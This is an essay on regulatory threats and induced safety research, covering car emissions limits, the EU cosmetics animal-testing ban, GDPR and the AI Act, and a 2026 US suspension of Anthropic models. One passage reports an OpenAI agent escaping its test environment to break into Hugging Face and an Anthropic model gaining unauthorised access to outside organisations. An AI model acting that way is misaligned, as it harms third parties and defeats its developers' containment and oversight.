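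This only works if each firm is confident that the other won't develop a clean engine. Once B has one, A earns $7 billion by developing its own and nothing otherwise, so A develops one too. Even the possibility that B will develop one can be enough. If *p* is the chance that B does, A earns an average of 9 − 2*p* billion dollars by developing its own and 10 − 10*p* billion by doing nothing, so developing is better whenever *p* is above one in eight. Firms can be much more confident about each other if they can share their plans, so the 1969 lawsuit matters here. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the settlement prohibited carmakers from exchanging unpublished policies on emission devices and from filing joint statements with the agencies that set emission limits.

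A's decision also depends on how much the only firm with a clean engine could earn. If that were more than $13 billion, A would profit from developing one even if it were certain that B would not.

The D.C. Circuit feared a worse version, in which the regulator gives in if any large firm fails. The judges thought that if one of the big three couldn't comply, the EPA would probably relax the standard to whatever the slowest could meet. A firm that had already prepared for the stricter standard would then be stuck with cars that cost more and drove worse. Suppose this disadvantage shifts $1 billion of profit from the firm that invested to the one that didn't. If only A invests, A ends up with $6 billion and B with $11 billion. Each firm now does better by not investing, whatever the other does, and one firm's success no longer makes the threat credible again.

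One EPA official, George Allen, came close to announcing such a policy at the 1972 hearings. He argued that if the agency wrongly refused a delay, it could relax the limits later, but if it wrongly granted one, it probably couldn't correct the mistake. That was sensible from the agency's point of view, but it also gave carmakers reason to think the deadline might move if they failed to meet it.

Gersbach and Glazer show that a tax on emissions may not solve the problem, but tradeable permits can. The likely reason is that a firm with a clean engine can sell spare permits to a firm without one. The slower firm can then stay open by paying its rival, so the regulator doesn't have to choose between closing it and giving in. They also show that if every firm invests, permits may be cheap and go untraded, so a lack of trading can mean the policy worked.

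### What the carmakers invented anyway

The carmakers invested, so they must have taken the threat at least partly seriously. In May 1972 no car had completed 50,000 miles within the limits. Eleven months later, six of GM's test cars had run the full distance. Three of them met the limits and two came close. The court had thought Ford was well ahead of GM, but by Ruckelshaus's estimates GM had overtaken it. Neither firm could have been confident that the other would fail.

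*State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (National Academies, 2006) credits the 1970 law, despite the delays, with the two-way catalyst of 1975 and the three-way catalyst of 1981. The law set a level of emissions and left the choice of technology open. In *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, Gerard and Lave (2005) used the episode to study what such rules need to work.

In a more systematic study based on patents, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation*, Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011) found that both carmakers and their suppliers innovated under the limits. They collected 2,098 American patents on car emission controls that firms applied for between 1970 and 1998. They measured how strict the rules were by the estimated cost of the emission equipment on a car, and tested whether firms patented more as that cost rose. They ran the test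 separately for each period of about four years, and controlled for differences between firms and for the total number of car patents. Their earlier working paper, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (2007), describes the method.

Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the time of the two laws that set emission limits that cars could not yet meet. The association was stronger in the first period, when the limits were tougher. In 1978–81 it was weakly negative, although the limits were still tightening. Annual patents rose steeply in the early 1970s, started to fall mid-decade and stayed below 50 until the late 1980s.

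Equipment costs jumped in 1975 and again in 1981, when catalysts went into cars, but patenting had begun to fall by 1975. Most of the invention therefore seems to have come while firms expected the rule, before it applied in full. The decline could mean that carmakers had stopped believing in the deadlines, or that they had solved most of the problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that firms may have largely worked out the three-way catalyst by the mid-1970s.

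The study has no comparison group that was exempt from the rules, so other events in the early 1970s could explain some of the rise. It also doesn't show whether total research increased, since the extra work on emissions may have replaced other projects. There is better evidence that the rules changed the direction of the work. Carmakers had preferred to adjust their engines, and the strict limits pushed them to adopt catalysts, which they had resisted. The court noted that legislators had wanted the industry to study new kinds of engine, but most of the work went into cleaning up the exhaust of the old one. Two Japanese firms, Honda and Toyo Kogyo (the maker of Mazda cars), planned to sell engines in the United States that didn't need a catalyst.

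Because the limits applied to sales, they gave carmakers no reason to move abroad. ICCT's *International Competitiveness and the Auto Industry* (2017) makes this point about car-market rules in general. American firms may even have gained an advantage. Lee and colleagues found that patenting by the six leading American firms rose with compliance costs in the early 1970s, even after allowing for foreign firms' patenting, though this advantage had disappeared by the 1990s.

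### When a threat against a few large firms is believed

The EPA was much more willing to enforce the law against a small firm. International Harvester couldn't make its light trucks and similar vehicles comply, and in 1972 the agency refused it a delay on the grounds that the major companies would satisfy demand for new cars. The court spared the company by ruling that the strict limits didn't cover light trucks. A threatened ban is most credible when customers can buy from someone else, and a government can sometimes arrange this by narrowing the ban. Ruckelshaus expected a few models to miss the interim limits in California and assumed that others would replace them, so he could realistically enforce a ban there. Ford and GM had themselves proposed special limits for the state.

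Outside firms also make it harder for large firms to resist a rule together. Catalyst makers profited only if the rule stayed in force, and ten of the 15 firms with the most emission patents were suppliers. Volvo and Honda competed for the same buyers but were not in the group that the Justice Department had sued. But California's early experience shows that suppliers will leave if they can't rely on the rule.

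The regulator also needs its own information about what is possible. Carmakers held most of the test data, and their forecasts were sometimes far off. Chrysler testified that the 1975 limits would worsen fuel economy, according to Muskie, but its 1975 cars were 12% more fuel-efficient. The EPA could order firms to hand over test results, and the National Academy of Sciences independently assessed feasibility. Its 1972 assessment favoured the carmakers, so an independent assessment can weaken a threat as well as strengthen it.

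A threat is also less credible after a government has retreated once. The carmakers' success in 1973 gave them reason to ask for another delay, and the US government's quick reversal of its 2026 order against Anthropic may have a similar effect on AI developers. A retreat does less harm if the firms that met the original deadline don't lose by it. The D.C. Circuit considered making slower firms build some cars to the stricter limit, or compensating the faster ones with public money, but concluded that Congress had provided for neither.

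## The European ban on cosmetics tested on animals

The European Union first legislated against selling cosmetics tested on animals in 1993, and the ban took full effect in 2013. Companies still had to show that their ingredients were safe, and for some kinds of harm nobody knew how to do that without animals, so selling a new ingredient often required a new kind of test. The ban is therefore a good case for studying whether the threat of a ban can get firms to pay for research on safety testing.

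### From a movable deadline to a fixed one

The 1993 directive was due to ban the sale of cosmetics with animal-tested ingredients from 1 January 1998. Legislators chose that date for political reasons. The EU had founded ECVAM, its centre for checking alternative tests, only in 1992, and no alternative had yet passed its checks. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Animal Testing Provisions in Regulation (EC) 1223/2009* (2013), the directive also required the Commission to propose a delay of at least two years if alternatives were not ready. The Commission moved the date to June 2000 and then to June 2002.

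Firms had little incentive to look for replacements for the animal tests, because the ban would start only once somebody had found them. A firm that wanted to keep using animals was better off if nobody looked. The law itself guaranteed that the ban would wait, whereas American carmakers could only hope that Congress would move their deadlines if they failed.

In 2000 the Commission proposed replacing the ban on sales with a ban on testing inside the EU, and delaying the ban on testing ingredients until alternatives existed. The European Parliament and the national governments overruled the Commission. Their 2003 directive postponed the sales ban a third time, but set dates that applied whether or not alternatives existed and that only new legislation could change.

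| Date | What became illegal in the EU |
|---|---|
| September 2004 | Testing finished cosmetics on animals |
| March 2009 | Testing cosmetic ingredients on animals; selling cosmetics that rely on new animal tests for simpler effects, such as eye irritation |
| March 2013 | Selling cosmetics that rely on new animal tests for any effect on human health |

Companies could keep using the results of older tests. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *The EU bans cosmetics testing on animals* (2003) reported that the ban would apply immediately to any test that already had a replacement. A firm that helped develop a new method could therefore still bring the ban forward, but only by a few years.

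The 2013 date stayed in some doubt because the directive told the Commission to propose new legislation if alternatives to animal tests would not be ready in time. In September 2011 the Commission reported that they would not be. The trade news site CosmeticOBS noted in *Animal testing* (2011) that there was no plan yet to reconsider the date. Industry and regulators in several countries, including France, Germany and Italy, wanted more time. The Commission considered a seven-year delay and exemptions for especially valuable ingredients, but on 11 March 2013, the day of the deadline, it announced that it would propose neither. Its *On the animal testing and marketing ban* (2013) argued that legislators had set the date knowing that alternatives might not be ready, and that any change could weaken the determination to develop them.

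### Who paid for the research

The EU spent about €238 million on alternatives to animal testing between 2007 and 2011, including about €38 million for ECVAM and related work. National governments also contributed, with Germany spending €42.5 million between 2000 and 2009. This money paid for methods that other industries could use too.

Industry's share is harder to establish, because the European Commission had no total. One company said it had spent €30 million over 25 years, another $285 million in all, and a third €3 million a year on outside research. The clearest figure comes from SEURAT-1, a research programme that ran from 2011 to 2015, to which the Commission and the cosmetics industry each contributed €25 million. More than 70 research teams used computer models and tests on cells to try to predict the damage that repeated exposure to a chemical does to the body. The programme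 was meant to prove that this approach could work, and it was due to end two years after the deadline, so firms can't have expected it to save their new ingredients in time.

Industry's €5 million a year was about seven cents for every €1,000 of European cosmetics sales, which totaled about €72 billion in 2010. Including firms' own research would raise the figure, though probably not enough to make testing science a large expense for the industry.

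Some of the research paid off commercially. One cosmetics company developed a laboratory-grown human skin that now replaces animals in skin irritation tests. It also sells the skin to others, which the Commission describes as a business in its own right. New tests can also be much cheaper and faster. A cell-based test for cancer risk costs €12,000–35,000 per substance and takes two to seven weeks, while the animal test costs €1–1.5 million and takes three years. However, the cell-based test replaces only part of the animal test.

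### The methods that regulators accepted

ECVAM or a similar body must first check that a new method works. Independent scientists then review the results, and ECVAM publishes a recommendation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, can then adopt the method as a test guideline, which makes it much easier to use internationally. The table shows which stage the methods for each kind of harm had reached by March 2013.

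| Kind of harm | Sales ban | Replacement for the animal test by March 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin corrosion | 2009 | Full; regulators accepted laboratory-grown skin in 2004 |
| Skin irritation | 2009 | Full; regulators accepted laboratory-grown skin in 2010 |
| Harm triggered by light; absorption through the skin | 2009 | Full |
| Eye irritation | 2009 | Partial; regulators accepted tests on cattle corneas and chicken eyes in 2009, and a third method in 2012 |
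| Genetic damage; poisoning from a single dose | 2009 | Partial |
| Skin allergy | 2013 | None accepted; two methods had passed scientific review |
| Cancer | 2013 | None accepted; a partial replacement was before the OECD |
| Harm from repeated doses; harm to reproduction; how the body absorbs and breaks down a substance | 2013 | None, and experts could not say when one would come |

Progress was fastest for harm to the skin, which researchers can grow in a laboratory. Repeated doses may harm any organ, and the Commission expected that replacing animal tests for this harm would take a combination of cell tests and computer models. Progress on skin allergy was in between. Experts thought that a full replacement would not be ready until 2017–19 and that validation and acceptance would take another three to six years, although they expected simpler methods sooner. By 2016 the OECD had approved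 some non-animal tests for skin allergy.

### Before and after the dates became firm

The Commission's main evidence that the deadlines worked is a count of validated methods, which rose from 6 in 1998–2002 to 13 in 2003–09. Because the second period is two years longer, the rate rose less, from 1.2 methods a year to about 1.9, or roughly 55%. If the rate had never changed, at least 13 of the 19 methods would fall in the second period by chance about one time in four.

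The timing doesn't fit perfectly either, because validation and acceptance usually take years, so scientists had probably begun work on the methods of 2003 and 2004 while the old, movable deadline was in force. ECVAM was also still young in 1998 and may simply have become better at its job. The EU also passed REACH, a 2006 law that requires safety data on most chemicals and so created a much larger market for cheap tests. The United States and Japan had set up their own validation bodies.

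There is no control group, such as a similar industry that faced no ban, and one would be hard to find because firms in every industry can use the same methods. The evidence that the threat caused the research is therefore mostly testimony. Animal welfare groups, governments and companies all told the Commission that the deadlines had sped up the work. The companies' testimony carries some weight because they were asking for a delay, and this admission weakened their case. But HBW Insight's *EU phasing in animal testing ban* (2009) reports that their trade association, Colipa, also claimed its members had begun the work long before the bans. This was true of at least one company, since the one that had been spending for 25 years must have started in the 1980s.

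The fall in animal testing inside the EU is poor evidence that the deadlines worked. European laboratories used 3,630 animals for cosmetics in 1999, 1,618 in 2003 and 344 in 2009, with an unexplained jump to 8,988 in 2004. More than half of the fall came before the 2003 directive could have had much effect. Many companies had also moved their testing abroad, and by 2008 about 90% of it took place there. In 2010, a year after testing in the EU became illegal, large companies still ran 185 tests for the health effects with the 2013 deadline, compared with an average of 213 a year over the decade. The testing ban mostly changed where companies tested, and only the sales ban gave them a reason to stop.

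A later study, *Continuing Animal Tests on Cosmetic Ingredients for REACH in the EU* (Knight, Rovida and colleagues, 2021), provides a better comparison. It examined the REACH files on 413 ingredients used only in cosmetics. After 2009, animal tests for eye irritation, skin irritation and genetic damage, all of which had accepted alternatives, fell by about 90%. Tests for single-dose and repeated-dose toxicity fell by about half, and tests for harm to reproduction rose slightly. This suggests that firms stopped testing on animals mainly where they had accepted alternatives. The comparison is rough because sales bans came four years later for some effects than for others, and REACH was also requiring new tests at the time.

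### Tests that chemicals law still required

Knight and colleagues also found 104 animal tests on 63 of these ingredients that firms carried out after the relevant deadline. At least 88 were definitely or probably done for REACH. The true number is likely higher, because the researchers left out any ingredient that might have had another use. In some cases the European Chemicals Agency, which runs REACH, had rejected a firm's alternative evidence and demanded an animal test.

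In 2013 the Commission took the view that testing an ingredient used only in cosmetics for a cosmetics-related effect would always count as cosmetics testing. A year later the European Chemicals Agency published guidance allowing such tests to protect factory workers and the environment. The German company Symrise challenged an order to test two sunscreen ingredients, homosalate and 2-ethylhexyl salicylate, and lost before the agency's appeal board in 2020. *Animals still die in the name of beauty*, by Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal testing, reports that Symrise lost again at the EU's General Court in November 2023.

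These decisions reduce the value of research on alternatives, because a method that satisfies one regulator is worth much less to a firm if another can still insist on the animal test. In Citeline's *Regulatory Acceptance Of Non-Animal Test Methods Holding Back Cosmetics Innovation*, Erin Hill, who heads an industry-backed research body, also complains that companies already trust the new methods enough to launch products, but can't register those products because regulators lack confidence in the methods.

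### The effect on new ingredients

Before 2013, a large company introduced about 80 new ingredients a year. The Commission estimated that such a company would lose the eight or so that no industry had used before, since nobody would have safety data on them. In the worst case, the company would also lose 21–36 of the 72 that came from other industries, for a total of 29–44, but the Commission expected the real loss to be considerably smaller. Companies can use data from tests for food, medicines or REACH, and about 90% of cosmetic ingredients have uses outside cosmetics.

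The industry's own forecasts were more pessimistic. Large companies expected to lose 3–20% of their turnover by 2015, and 76% of them predicted that research would move out of Europe. Colipa collected these forecasts while arguing for a delay, and the Commission could not check them independently.

It isn't clear how ingredient innovation changed after the ban. Citeline's *Cosmetic Ingredient Innovation In An Increasingly Cruelty-Free World* reports little visibility into new ingredients since 2013, although it found a workable route to market. Companies already relied on familiar ingredients for about 90% of their reformulated products before the ban, so a later shift toward old ingredients would be hard to see. The ban may also have had drawbacks that a count of new products would miss. By 2013 the EU's scientific committee on consumer safety had begun to encounter substances it could not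 assess because the data on the 2009 group of effects were missing or inadequate.

The Rose Sheet's *Landmark EU Ruling* explains that a company can test an ingredient on animals for another country and still sell it in the EU, as long as it doesn't use those results to prove safety there. The sales ban therefore did not force companies to choose between Europe and countries that required animal tests.

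### Why the threat led to research on testing

The fixed date probably mattered because, after 2003, a company that did no research into alternatives could no longer count on the European Commission to postpone the ban. In 2013 cosmetics law was the only EU legislation that prohibited animal tests whether or not alternatives existed. Other laws allowed them as a last resort, and the Commission conceded in its *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (June 2026) that overall progress in replacing them had been too slow. Those laws also cover more of the kinds of harm that are difficult to assess without animals, so the lack of a deadline only partly explains the slow progress.

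Industry warned that a ban without alternatives would eventually cut research, because companies would earn less and might move the work elsewhere. Without yearly figures for company spending, it's impossible to tell whether this happened after 2013. Companies could still hope to sell blocked ingredients, but this incentive was modest for most of them, since the Commission's worst case affected only about 2.5–3% of products a year. In the first section's model, a firm with little at stake spends little on safety, even if it fully believes the threat.

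The condition was also clear, because companies had a list of the effects they needed to test for and a known procedure for getting a new method accepted. Scientists could check a method against substances whose effects they already knew from decades of animal studies. Frontier AI developers have no comparable set of models that everyone agrees are dangerous or safe, which makes it much harder to prove that a new safety test works. Their problem looks more like repeated-dose toxicity than skin irritation. For repeated-dose toxicity, a firm deadline and €50 million of joint funding did not produce a replacement for animal tests in time.

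Shared funding helped because an accepted test is useful to every company, including those that paid nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs €50 million to develop and would be worth €5 million to each of 24 companies, or €120 million in total. No company would pay for it alone, but if all of them contributed, each would pay about €2.1 million. The trade association could collect money from its members, and the EU's matching funds doubled each contribution. A company that can sell its method, as the maker of the laboratory-grown skin did, has less need for shared funding.

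## European data and AI rules

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and lets regulators threaten to remove any general-purpose model from the market. It became law in August 2024 but takes effect in stages, so firms have had years to react to rules that did not yet bind them. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018, so there is a longer record of how investors respond to it.

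### Powers over AI models

The European Commission lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. All nine cover particular uses or outputs, so none keeps general-purpose models as such off the market.

Since August 2025, providers of the most advanced models have also had to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office can escalate a case. It can demand documents, then evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and then request changes. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), it can ask the provider to restrict,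 withdraw or recall the model.

Developers can release a model without permission, but they face the threat of a later ban. If a provider offers to reduce the model's risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case without a ban.

The threat may be weaker than it sounds, because the Commission "requests" a withdrawal and the penalty for refusing is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. A hypothetical developer earning $40 billion a year, a quarter of it in the EU, would face a maximum fine of $1.2 billion. If it withdrew, it would lose that much revenue in about six weeks. A developer that cared only about money might therefore pay the fine and keep selling. An outright refusal seems unlikely, since the Commission could presumably fine the developer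 again and few companies want an open fight with 27 governments. Even so, the amount at stake may be closer to the fine than to the value of the whole European market.

### Deadlines that moved and deadlines that held

The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores exams, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. They require providers to assess risks, document how a system works and arrange human oversight before selling it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as lifts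 and toys.

The Commission's reason for the delay was that companies still lacked technical standards for compliance. Industry engineers sit on the committees that write these standards, so slow work there can postpone the rule. This resembles regulatory hold-up, even if nobody intended it. Firms that had prepared for 2026 lost some of the advantage they had paid for. The Commission had wanted to tie the new date to the readiness of the standards, but legislators chose fixed dates, according to a Council statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. They had also chosen fixed dates for cosmetics in 2003.

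The same package of amendments also banned AI systems that generate manipulated sexual images without consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation of X, the social network, in January 2026 after its AI tool Grok produced such images. Legislators then passed the ban, which has applied since 2 December, about eleven months after the scandal. Few legitimate businesses stood to lose from it, which probably made it easier to pass than the high-risk rules.

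The powers over general-purpose models also began on schedule, so frontier developers have less reason to doubt their deadlines than companies that make hiring software do.

### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of those powers involves two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.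 The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing. Others, according to Bloomberg's sources, think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk. If in-house testing is exempt, the threat of enforcement gives developers a reason to spend on making released models safer, but much less reason to spend on containing unreleased ones.

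Christoph also doubts that the AI Office has enough people. The unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and a report by Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating, but he gives no figures for what they spent.

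Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed a code of practice on how to meet the Act's requirements before the AI Office could compel them to do anything. Meta did not sign. The Commission had promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more questions. But signing is easy, and it doesn't show whether a company spent more on safety than it would have anyway.

### American venture capital after the GDPR

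The strongest European evidence on investment comes from the GDPR. The law restricts how companies collect and use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. It rarely keeps a product off the market, so it is better evidence about the effects of costly rules than about the effects of bans. Legislators adopted it in April 2016, two years before enforcement began.

Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compared 97,717 venture capital deals in 24 EU countries and the United States from 2014 to 2019, before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. They separated deals led by American investors from those led by Europeans. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) reports that, relative to US deals, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% and the amount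 invested by 13%, or about $1.6 billion a year. European investors did not cut back by a statistically significant amount.

Start-ups that depended on data lost the most, and those raising money for the first time lost more than those that already had investors. The average distance between a lead investor's headquarters and the European company fell by 14%, and more Americans joined European-led deals. American investors seem to have found it harder to judge from a distance whether a European start-up could comply, so they relied on partners who knew the law.

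One rival explanation is that the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% at the start of 2018, which made American companies more attractive months before the GDPR took effect. But a tax cut would not explain why data-related start-ups suffered most. This kind of comparison also double-counts money that moved from European to American companies, as a European loss and an American gain, though the American market is large enough to keep the error small.

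*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), an earlier study covering less than a year of enforcement, found that European ventures declined relative to American ones in number of deals, total funding and funding per deal. The longer study found that the American retreat eased over time, so some of the early loss was probably postponed investment. But the estimates may also understate the loss, because investors had two years' notice and some may have withdrawn before enforcement began.

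The 21% and 13% come from the June 2025 version of the later paper. In a revised version with the same title, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) focus more on who leads deals, and still find that American investors became less likely to lead an investment group or invest alone. The Data Catalyst Institute, a technology policy group, supported two of the researchers who wrote the June version.

### Patents and research spending

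Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, published by the London School of Economics, conclude that European rules have not suppressed innovation. Research intensity, the share of national income spent on research and development, averaged 3.55% in the United States and 2.22% in the EU in 2021–23. Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, they estimate that regulatory stringency explains 1.7% of the long-run gap, with an uncertainty range of −4.0% to 9.7%. They attribute 51% of the gap to fragmented capital markets, 48% to Europe's smaller high-tech sector and 34% to public research funding. These shares add up to more than 100% because the causes overlap.

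That is decent evidence that general red tape isn't the main reason Europe does less research. It offers little evidence about digital rules, because the measure of stringency is an OECD index of general product market regulation. The method could also hide an effect of the GDPR. If the law drove away American investors, the estimate would attribute the loss to the depth of venture capital, which it says explains 12% of the gap.

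Their patent results depend on which patents they count. The table shows the growth in European Patent Office applications around each law. The filtered columns include only patents with applicants from at least two countries or inventors from at least three, which the authors treat as a sign of quality.

| Patents | EU, all | US, all | EU, filtered | US, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology: 2015–17 to 2019–22 | +23% | +47% | +71% | +44% |
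| Core AI: 2016–20 to 2021 | +98% | +79% | +127% | +105% |

With the filter, Europe leads in privacy patents instead of trailing, but the filter probably favours Europe because it keeps a patent shared between a French and a German company and drops one shared between companies in California and Texas. After the GDPR, privacy technology's share of EU patents was also 4.6 percentage points lower than expected from a weighted mix of other countries, a gap that could easily be chance.

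The AI figures mostly predate the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. The comparison includes only one later year, so at most it captures a first reaction to the proposal. AI patents in the rest of the world grew by 102%, slightly more than in the EU. Tomić and Dragičević also find that European AI patents rose along with the number of EU policy documents on AI, and infer that firms were responding to the expected rules. But the number of documents can only go up, and AI patents were rising almost everywhere after technical breakthroughs.

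### Studies of the AI Act's announcement

Two studies look for effects of the AI Act's announcement, and both deserve less weight than the GDPR work. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined six years of approvals, patents and venture funding for medical devices that use AI. It found no sustained, statistically significant change after the announcement, except for a difference in average levels between EU and non-EU countries in OECD data, which may have existed before the announcement. Medical devices are also an unlikely place to find an early effect, because they already needed certification in Europe and the Act's high-risk duties for them were still years away.

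Student research on AI start-ups found the opposite and ranks last as evidence. It used a commercial database of more than 55,000 companies and found that fewer AI start-ups formed in the EU, relative to the United States, after April 2021. The period ends in 2023, by which time ChatGPT had set off an investment boom centred on California that could have produced the same gap without any European law.

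These results conflict partly because the researchers ask different questions and measure different outcomes. European privacy patents grew by 23% after the GDPR, so Tomić and Dragičević can fairly say that there was no absolute decline, but American ones grew twice as fast, which a critic can fairly call a loss for Europe. The absence of a decline proves little in a growing field, and the comparison with America is weakened because the United States was pulling ahead for other reasons. The outcomes also change at different speeds. A foreign investor can stop leading European deals within months, while patents and medical approvals reflect work that began years earlier. A rule can therefore reduce American funding for European start-ups well before it changes the number of patents, or without ever doing so.

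### The managers' experiment

One experiment directly measured the effect of a prospective AI rule, though before generative AI became widely used. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, surveyed managers at American businesses in health care, transport and retail. According to an early draft, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), the researchers randomly assigned 1,245 managers in August 2019 to read different short texts. The control group read about concerns such as bias and safety, with no mention of law. Others read about a bill that would make large firms disclose how their AI systems worked, the approach of their industry's regulator, a California privacy law, or existing laws that already applied to AI.

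Managers who read about the bill planned to use AI in 0.55 fewer business processes, about 16% below the average of 3.4. All four groups that read about regulation gave safety more weight than the control group did. Those who read about the bill also moved about 3 percentage points of their AI budget into strategy, mostly from staff training and purchased software. Neither the total AI budget nor plans for patents and new products fell significantly.

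The managers who read only about existing laws cut their plans at least as much as those who read about the bill, although their legal position had not changed. Part of the effect therefore came from being reminded of legal risk, so a threatened law might have less effect on managers whose lawyers remind them of that risk every week.

These were stated intentions, and the managers were customers for AI. A hospital can postpone buying software with little harm, but a frontier developer that waits may lose its market. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the researchers, similarly suggests that rules could slow companies that use AI while spurring those that produce it, though the experiment did not test this. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the researchers, has since joined Anthropic as Chief Global Affairs Officer.

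### Italy's block of ChatGPT

In late March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT without processing data, so it cut off access from Italy, although the order did not ban the service by name.

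Two weeks later the authority published a list of conditions and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet most of them. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data and given Europeans a form to object to their data being used in training. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent, and new users had to give their date of birth. OpenAI told the authority that it could not yet correct false statements ChatGPT made about people, and offered to delete the information instead.

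Italy's block on ChatGPT was a conditional ban that worked quickly because OpenAI could meet the conditions with new web pages, forms and age checks, without training a new model. If the data protection authority had insisted that ChatGPT stop making false statements about people, OpenAI could not have complied in a month and might have kept ChatGPT out of Italy for much longer.

The same authority had less leverage over DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In January 2025, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. A developer that earns little in a market and has no staff there has less reason to negotiate.

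### Delayed launches and laboratories that stayed

Companies have also held back AI products in the EU without any order to do so.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta's assistant, Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
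| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

Only some of these delays clearly had a legal cause. Ireland's data protection regulator said Google had not given it enough information about Bard. The regulator also asked Meta to pause plans to train AI on Europeans' posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Translation and limited computing power may explain other delays. Some products, including GPT-4, launched in Europe and America on the same day, so the table doesn't show what usually happens.

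Meta and Apple also had a reason to blame regulators, because delays that annoy European customers put pressure on lawmakers. The companies surely knew this when they publicly criticised EU rules in 2024. They may still have been sincere, since both went months without European users for the delayed products.

Meta went furthest, releasing open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) that could interpret images in September 2024 under a licence that gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. It kept running the AI laboratory it had opened in Paris in 2015, where researchers had helped build its first Llama model. Two of them had left in 2023 to help found Mistral AI, also in Paris. The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before that, so the threat of European rules evidently did not stop researchers from starting a frontier company there.

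A company can block a country's users by changing its software or licence, and can reverse the change just as easily. OpenAI left Italy and came back within a month, whereas BASF planned to take two years to move part of its plant-science staff to North Carolina. An AI laboratory also doesn't need local customers if it can sell its models elsewhere, and the seed companies that kept their laboratories in Ghent had found the same for their own products. A threat to European sales is therefore likely to delay European launches well before it moves research, though it could still influence where a company opens its next laboratory. A later section covers where developers train their models.

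Patent records are a poor way to check whether researchers have left Europe, because a European who moves to California and joins Google counts as an American inventor. In 2022 European applicants filed about 98 AI patents with inventors living in the United States, while American applicants filed about 77 with inventors living in the EU. Tomić and Dragičević read this as evidence against a brain drain, but the figures suggest only that European companies relied on researchers in America slightly more than American companies relied on researchers in Europe.

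## The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide. Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT had applied only in Italy. The US order lasted 18 days and came while Anthropic was preparing to go public, so there is an unusually full record of what the company then did about safety and how investors valued the company.

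### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

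Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Trump administration. In February, the president had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models because Anthropic would not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But the two sides were cooperating on AI safety, and Anthropic had worked with officials for weeks on an executive order, signed on 2 June, that created a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release.

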